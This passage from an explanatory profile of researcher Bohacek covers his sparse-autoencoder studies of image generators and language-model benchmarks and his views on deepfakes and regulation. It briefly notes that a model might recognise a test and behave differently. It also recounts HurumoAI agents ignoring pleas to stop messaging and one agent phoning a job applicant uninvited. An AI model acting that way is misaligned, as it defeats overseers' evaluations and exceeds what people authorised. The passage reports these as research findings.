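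The same puzzle affects their finding that rare concepts have the largest errors, especially among suppressed ones. If a concept averages 0.1 in real images and the generator never produces it, the formula gives about 0.48, which looks almost perfect. The researchers suggest that many blind spots come from having few training examples, and that adding or reweighting training data might help, which is plausible.

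Very small differences between a real image and its generated counterpart can also be a bad sign. Some of the closest matches repeated the same clothing outlines or arrangement of objects, which suggests that the generator had memorised a template from its training data. The team judged this by eye, without the known training images that Bohacek and Farid used in *GenAI Confessions*.

The paper also compares Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a version trained further by direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of outputs and trains the model towards the one people preferred. Earlier work had argued that such training makes a model's output less varied. Here the DPO version's images were closer to their real counterparts, with a lower median difference and a narrower spread. The two findings are compatible, because a model can depict each caption more faithfully but in fewer ways. Bohacek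 and colleagues could not measure that kind of variety because they generated only one image per caption.

They also looked at which concepts appear together. The generators produced roughly as many combinations as real images contain, but a substantial share differed from those in real images. The team suggests that this may contribute to failures in scenes with several objects.

All four generators are old. The Stable Diffusion versions date from 2022 and the other two from 2023. The paper appeared at ICLR, an AI conference, in 2026, and its listing there still has the same four. *RAIGen* (2026), a related project by other researchers, uses SAEs to find attributes that generators rarely produce and extends the search to SDXL, also from 2023. Current generators may have filled many of these gaps, which others can check with the code Bohacek and his colleagues have published.

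### Using concepts to change a picture

A dictionary of concepts can also help control a generator. *LouvreSAE* (Panda, Fein and colleagues, 2025) uses such a dictionary to redraw a photograph in the style of a chosen artist. The first author, Raina Panda, lists Washington High School as her affiliation, and Bohacek is the last author.

They define an artist's style as whatever recurs across works with different subjects. Their SAE splits CLIP embeddings into 20,480 concepts, of which about 32 are active in a typical image. They trained it on about five million pictures, with extra weight on art. To describe a style, the program takes about 40 works by one artist, keeps the concepts active in at least 60% of them, and records the average strength of each concept. The profile is a list that a person can read and edit. Paul Cézanne and Pierre-Auguste Renoir share many concepts, but "thick brushwork"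 is stronger in Cézanne's profile.

The decoder then turns the profile back into a direction in embedding space. The program adds this direction to the photograph's embedding and passes the sum to Kandinsky 2.2, which generates the picture. Here the SAE works on numbers that the generator uses. If raising one concept's activation makes the picture more painterly, that is more direct evidence of what the concept does than a collection of images in which it is active.

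Panda and colleagues compared LouvreSAE with three existing methods. The style error measures how much the textures differ from the artist's, and the content error measures how much the picture differs from the original photograph. The time includes learning the style.

| Method | Generator | Style error (×10⁻⁵) | Content error | Seconds for one picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LouvreSAE | Kandinsky 2.2 | 1.73 | 35.04 | 35 |
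| InstantStyle | SDXL | 2.48 | 22.94 | 78 |
| StyleShot | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 3.74 | 29.17 | 60 |
| B-LoRA | SDXL | 16.3 | 42.53 | 690 |

LouvreSAE was the fastest and came closest to the artist's style, but it changed the photograph more than InstantStyle and StyleShot did. Panda and colleagues argue that some change is desirable because an artist's style includes layout and perspective. They also concede that subject matter leaks into the profiles. Impressionist brushwork mostly appears in pictures of gardens and landscapes, so the SAE may learn the brushwork and the subjects together. The methods also run on different generators, so the table can't separate the effect of the SAE from that of its generator, Kandinsky.

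The comparison with another SAE is cleaner because the generator stayed the same. When Panda and colleagues replaced their SAE with one trained only on general web images, the style error rose to 2.18, so the extra art in their SAE's training data probably helped.

### Scoring language models concept by concept

Developers usually compare language models by their overall scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. An overall score can hide large differences between topics. On a mathematics benchmark with an overall score of 54%, an earlier analysis found scores between 27% and 74% on individual topics. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) breaks scores down much further, using SAEs that read a language model's own internal activations. The paper first appeared in December 2025 and was revised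 in June 2026. Most of the other authors work at Google DeepMind.

The method measures each concept's coverage and performance. Coverage is how active the concept is across a benchmark's questions relative to the average for all concepts, so a value of 1 is average. Performance is the model's average score on the questions, with each question weighted by how active the concept is in it. If a concept has an activation of 0.6 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.2 on one it gets right, its performance is 0.2 divided by 0.8, or 0.25. The method then averages both measures over a set of benchmarks.

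The team applied the method to five open models, all small by current standards: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3 4B and a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The main results are for Llama on ten benchmarks covering facts, mathematics, reasoning, and ethics and bias. Bohacek analysed Llama at Stanford with his own time and resources.

The ten benchmarks covered concepts very unevenly. English Premier League football was among the best-covered concepts, while 314 concepts, about 1%, were missing from all ten. Several of the missing concepts concerned the assistant itself, such as explaining its limitations or why it needs more information, and others were legal, such as regulatory compliance. Individual benchmarks also lacked concepts that seem central to their purpose. For example, AGI Eval, a reasoning benchmark, did not cover "the need for thorough and objective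 assessment of evidence".

A test on SWE-Bench, a programming benchmark, also supports the coverage measure. The method flagged compilation and computer security as underrepresented, and none of the twelve software projects that supply the benchmark's tasks is a compiler or a security tool.

Llama performed best on concepts related to programming and being helpful, such as "Assistant expressing commitment to help or do its best". It performed worst on concepts such as politely rejecting inappropriate requests and keeping professional boundaries. Bohacek and colleagues link this to sycophancy, a tendency to please users that earlier research had documented. Llama's lowest scores were also on concepts involving time, palindromes and addition, all known weak points. They take these matches with known weaknesses as validation of the method.

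This check is weaker than the one on SWE-Bench. The dictionary has more than 45,000 concepts, so someone looking for familiar weaknesses near the bottom of the ranking would probably find a few in any case. The performance score also measures how well the model answers questions in which a concept is active, not how good it is at what the concept describes. These benchmarks barely test polite refusal by the team's own coverage measure, so a low score for it may only mean that the concept was slightly active on difficult questions about something else. Bohacek and colleagues list question difficulty among the method's limitations and leave correcting for it to future work.

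The performance scores at least varied little when the questions changed. The team repeated the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the questions, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.014. The team also analysed Llama's results with Gemma's SAE and found similar themes, though the individual concepts did not match one to one. If this holds for other models, researchers could apply the method to models whose internals they can't access.

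Bohacek's other 2026 paper on benchmarks, the co-written *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, is about the companies that report them.

### How far to trust the concepts

All three projects depend on SAE concepts being real and meaningful, which other researchers have questioned. One problem is that training an ordinary SAE twice from different random starting values may produce two different dictionaries, so a blind spot found with one might not exist in the other.

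The blind spots study used an "archetypal" SAE, a type Fel had helped develop. Every dictionary item must be a weighted average of embeddings from real images, with no negative weights and a total weight of 1. This keeps items out of regions with no data, and the team says it makes the results independent of the random start. But a reproducible dictionary may not match the concepts people use. The other two projects used SAEs without this constraint.

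While working on LouvreSAE, Panda and colleagues doubled the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. The SAE reconstructed embeddings just as well as before, capturing 73% of the variation, but a measure of how many independent directions the dictionary uses fell from 675 to 158, a drop that reconstruction alone would not have revealed.

It is also unclear how to tell a good SAE from a bad one. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 SAEs on image embeddings, including DINOv2's. For each concept, a language model wrote a description from captions of image patches, then used that description to predict where the concept would be active. The SAEs captured between 89% and 99% of the variation in the embeddings, but none averaged above 0.44 on this test, where a perfect score is 1. The usual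 measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with the test or with one another. Poor captions may explain some of the low scores, and the researchers did not test an archetypal SAE.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six standard measures of SAE quality for language models. Two of them failed basic checks, and at some settings they gave an SAE a worse score the longer it had trained. Even the most reliable measure distinguished similar SAEs poorly. Competency Gaps uses SAEs that other people trained, so it is subject to any flaws in them that these measures miss.

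Chanin also cites earlier studies in which SAEs did worse than simpler supervised methods. Someone who already knows what to look for can collect labelled examples and train a small classifier, often with better results. This objection is weaker against Bohacek's projects, which aim to find gaps that nobody has thought to label. But once an SAE has flagged bird feeders, an ordinary bird feeder detector could confirm the result. The team checked two concepts by hand, and checking a few hundred would show how often the SAE is right.

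Such checks would still miss whatever the SAE cannot represent. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, including Fel, argue in *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) that every type of SAE has built-in assumptions about how a network encodes concepts, which determine the concepts it can detect. If DINOv2 or the SAE has no concept for something, it would never appear on the list of blind spots, even if a generator failed at it every time.

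## What has he said about AI's risks, regulation and promise?

Bohacek has publicly explained why he wants people to understand AI systems, even though current methods are imperfect. He gave the fullest account of his views in an interview with Radio Prague International in autumn 2025. He added to it on a podcast in February 2026 and in a blog post that May.

### Does safe use require understanding?

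Bohacek told Radio Prague International that current AI systems are black boxes, because people can see the input and the output but what happens in between is largely a mystery. He compared them with a plane, which passengers can benefit from without knowing how it works because they rely on an engineer who does know and who checks it before take-off. "Right now there are no engineers for AI," he said. He finds this troubling if AI is going to research drugs and vaccines or decide who gets a loan, and he wants people to be able to audit such systems and understand their decisions.

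The argument assumes that a technology is safe to rely on only if somebody understands it. Medicine fits this assumption poorly. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without anyone fully knowing how it works, because trials showed that it helps. A trial can test a drug proposed by an AI system in the same way, however the system arrived at it. An auditor can also test loan decisions from outside, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex or address and comparing the results.

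In February 2026, Bohacek appeared on *Will AI take our jobs?*, an episode of the podcast No Such Thing. The episode included a news report about an AI tool that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used to pick out recruits with police experience. According to the report, the tool counted anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer", including compliance officers, so some recruits missed an eight-week training course. Testing the tool on a few invented résumés would have exposed the error without anyone looking inside the system.

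But testers find only the faults they think to look for, and a capable model might recognise a test and behave differently in it. Aircraft engineers have a theory that lets them predict how a wing will behave under loads they never tried, but nobody has a comparable theory of neural networks. Bohacek's argument is therefore strongest where tests can't cover the situations a system will meet, and weakest for a drug that must go through trials anyway. Sparse autoencoders are not yet reliable enough to provide that assurance, so for now most of it has to come from outside testing. Bohacek similarly advises ChatGPT's users to keep probing where it fails and to check its sources, because it makes things up to satisfy a request.

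In the May 2026 post, Bohacek wrote that AI systems "can and should be understood", and noted that the steam engine also worked before anyone had a theory of it. That is a fair reply to people who think neural networks must remain black boxes. But it is hard to reconcile with the plane comparison, because people ran steam engines for more than a century before thermodynamics explained them, and some boilers exploded during that time.

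On the podcast, he described interpretability as a very small field. He said some researchers even ask whether it is needed when they could push on towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.

### Can people still spot a deepfake?

Bohacek told Radio Prague International that anyone can make a deepfake of a person from five to ten seconds of their voice and one picture of their face. He accepts that deepfakes can be fun, but thinks disinformation, fraud and false evidence outweigh the benefits. Deepfake fraud was more common in the United States than in Europe at the time, and he expected it to become as common in Europe.

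By autumn 2025, Bohacek thought nobody could detect the best fakes without additional tools. A year or two earlier, he would have told people to count fingers or look for mismatched earrings, but he no longer had any such tips. The day before he said this, he had taken a phone call and could not tell whether the caller was a person.

His own research gives a more mixed picture. Few volunteers in the DeepSpeak-Agentic video calls said the AI agents had fooled them, but the agents may have been given away by their long pauses, which a recorded clip need not have. Bohacek may therefore be right about polished recordings but too pessimistic about live video. The volunteers' answers aren't enough to settle this, because a fair test would mix the best fakes with real clips and check whether people could tell them apart better than by guessing.

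Whether a fake deceives someone depends on its quality and on whether they have a reason to suspect it. Evan Ratliff, an American journalist who appeared on the podcast with Bohacek, once had an AI clone of his voice talk to friends through his own phone number. The clone was sometimes slow to respond, flat or too aggressive. A friend of thirty years did not realise at first that it was a machine. He thought something was wrong with Ratliff and became more and more upset.

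By May 2026 Bohacek was writing that AI-powered attacks "can and will be mitigated". He compared them with spam and phishing, which once seemed likely to ruin online communication but became a contained annoyance after engineers built filters and security protocols. He had also put his trust in tools in the interview. But an email provider can see a spam message arrive in thousands of inboxes, whereas a scammer with a cloned voice may call one person once. Deepfake detectors also become outdated quickly, as the tests on DeepSpeak showed, so mitigation is possible but not certain.

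### Rules for deepfakes, more freedom for research

In the interview, Bohacek asked for some regulation and, perhaps more importantly, for accountability from the big companies whose systems let anyone depict people without their consent. He singled out Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He said the law makes sense to some extent but needs more nuance and an update for the current state of AI and media, though he did not say what the new rule should be.

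A platform may host a fake that a user made elsewhere, or it may run the model that made the fake. Section 230 protects companies from liability for content that others provide, but it is less clear whether this covers a video generated by a company's own model. Lawmakers could therefore regulate the companies Bohacek has in mind without making every website liable for everything its users upload.

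He wants Europe to regulate how people make deepfakes and who gets to make them, but to be "much more permissive" with core research and investment. The interviewer, Hannah Vaughan, pointed out an apparent contradiction, since the European Union (EU) regulates more than the United States but attracts less research. Bohacek called it a good point but said the EU would not have enough capital even if it removed all its regulations. He said many people in the United States start companies on very preliminary ideas, and though most fail, the few that succeed make up for the losses. European investors, he said, put in smaller amounts and keep more control, so the boldest ideas go to America.

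He gave no figures for this, and he had just said that many start-ups he advised ignore the EU because they feel it has too much regulation. The claims are compatible because the start-ups were deciding where to sell, while Vaughan had asked where research happens. Deepfakes are harder to separate from core research. The same video model can produce a harmless film scene or a false confession, and a rule on who may make deepfakes would also affect forensic researchers like Bohacek unless it exempted them.

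In his May 2026 post, he calls for democratic regulation of AI in general because of the "sheer power imbalance" the technology creates, and says that democratic institutions need an update to match its pace and reach. He also wants copyright holders to decide whether and on what terms others may use their work, and cites music streaming as a precedent. Streaming services can count plays and pay for each one, but there is nothing as easy to count when a model has learned from billions of pictures. The test in *GenAI Confessions* can at best show that a model was trained on a picture, not how much that picture contributed to a particular output.

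### AI agents as colleagues

Bohacek was the technical advisor to *Shell Game*, Ratliff's podcast, for its second season, which ended in January 2026. For the show, Ratliff founded HurumoAI, a start-up staffed by AI agents, and later hired one human contractor. According to the podcast's finalist entry for the Online Journalism Awards, Ratliff launched the company with Bohacek's help.

Bohacek said on No Such Thing that the agents handled individual tasks well and were very good at imitating corporate language. But they took little initiative and did not remember work from one session to the next. When they began planning a company hike, they exchanged more than 150 messages in two hours. Ratliff had set them to respond to any incoming message, so his pleas to stop only produced more. When one agent did act on its own, it phoned a job applicant the night before her interview and started interviewing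 her. Bohacek said agents are confident, don't know what they don't know and are very bad at stopping, which he called a recipe for disaster.

He had expected HurumoAI's agents to cope better, and the experience made him think that mass layoffs were further off than many people feared. He argued that companies would automate particular tasks and processes, which do not correspond one to one to employees. He was more worried about entry-level jobs. Many of the previous year's Stanford graduates seemed to be having trouble finding work, and he thought AI was already replacing some of the work new employees do. People in Silicon Valley had told him that AI would make it so easy to start a company that newcomers could challenge established firms, but he had not seen that happen. His evidence comes mostly from people around him at one university, and it doesn't show how much of the slow hiring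 is due to AI rather than other causes. HurumoAI was also only one small company, using the agents available in 2025.

The hosts also asked him about the actor Ben Affleck's claim that progress in AI was levelling off. Bohacek said he didn't really know, but he thought companies had mostly used up the data they could find and doubted that they could gain much more from computing power. He thought further progress would be slow and expensive without a new idea as important as the transformer, though he could imagine large improvements within a few years if one emerged. AI has advanced rapidly since then, so the slowdown he described has not happened so far.

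### How much of the web is AI-written?

Bohacek said on the podcast that his Instagram feed was full of "AI slop", or mass-produced AI content, and that not knowing what is real undermines people's trust in the technology. He has also helped measure how far AI-generated text has spread on the web. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) examined fears that AI makes online text less varied and less accurate. Bohacek is the last of its four authors and the corresponding author. The others work at Imperial College London and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that keeps copies of web pages.

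The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* reports that the team drew 33 monthly samples of English-language websites from the Internet Archive, covering August 2022 to May 2025. They compared several AI-text detectors and chose Pangram v3, which did best in their robustness tests. By mid-2025, about 35% of newly published websites were wholly or partly AI-generated, compared with almost none before ChatGPT launched in late 2022.

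They then tested six common beliefs about the effects. Only two held up statistically: the range of meanings had narrowed, and the tone had become more positive. The paper opens with fears that include less varied style and lower factual accuracy, but neither was confirmed. They could still be real effects that are too small or too hard to measure for a study to detect. It is also easier to show that the two confirmed changes accompanied the spread of AI text than to show that AI caused them.

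The 35% refers to new websites, not the whole web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated the share among all pages a web crawler can reach, using 5.1 million pages in many languages and correcting for the detectors' mistakes. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text AI had written or edited. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central ones. The overall share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 a year in the two years before.

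A third count, by Chavda (2026) for the Pew Research Center, is much lower. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* reported that one in ten of 10,000 pages from July 2026 showed signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing. According to Visokay and colleagues, Pew counted the pages that a single detector flagged and did not correct for its errors. Pew also looked only at English pages, which should have raised its figure, because AI text is more common in English. The gap between 10% and 24% therefore shows how much these estimates depend on the detector and on how much AI editing a page needs to be counted. Dolezal and colleagues' 35% also depends on a single detector.

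### Should AI do more than avoid harm?

The other paper he co-authored is about alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and goals. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field has concentrated on preventing harm and should also aim to help people flourish. Bohacek is tenth of sixteen authors, including researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, so the argument can't be attributed to him in particular.

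Laukkonen and colleagues compare alignment with psychology, which for most of the twentieth century studied mental illness and only later turned to what makes a life go well. A system can obey every safety rule and still flatter its users or make them dependent on it. Training on people's preferences doesn't solve this, because people may prefer flattery to truth and a quick answer to understanding. Developers can't list every possible harm in advance, especially for agents that act on their own. They suggest that a system with a positive aim might avoid some harms that no rule covers. One measure they propose is whether an AI helps users complete a task while building their skills to do it alone next time.

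The most serious objection is paternalism, which they raise themselves. Somebody has to decide what flourishing means, and a company that builds its own definition into a model could steer millions of people towards it while calling this help. They reply that users and communities should choose the goals, and they distinguish between people authorising a system to hold them to their own long-term aims and a company setting those aims for them.

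Consent answers part of the objection, since someone who asks an AI to keep them studying has agreed to some nagging. But a company would still choose the default settings, and many people never change them. Laukkonen and colleagues also want models to resist short-term wishes that conflict with a user's stated long-term goals, so the model would have to judge whether the user has strayed from a goal or changed their mind. They concede that harm prevention has clearer success criteria, on which people can broadly agree. They describe their proposal as a complement to safety work and a research agenda rather than a full solution.

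### Optimism and catastrophic risk

Bohacek is optimistic about AI. He told Radio Prague International that this is part of his personality and "might not be fully supported by evidence". His main reason is that AI could give younger people more power to take on problems that older generations have neglected, such as climate change and polarisation. He also expects it to speed up drug discovery and other experimental science, because researchers can simulate many options before testing the most promising ones. He said countries are now competing to reach AGI first but will at some point realise that they need to collaborate, though he did not say what would lead them to do so.

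Vaughan ended by asking whether AI would take over humankind or cure all diseases. Bohacek answered that AI accelerates both good and bad things, depending on people's goals and values. In the May 2026 post, he called utopia and dystopia both "theoretically plausible" and placed the truth "much more in the middle". He did not say in the interview, the podcast or the post whether he thinks people could lose control of advanced AI, or how likely he considers a catastrophe.
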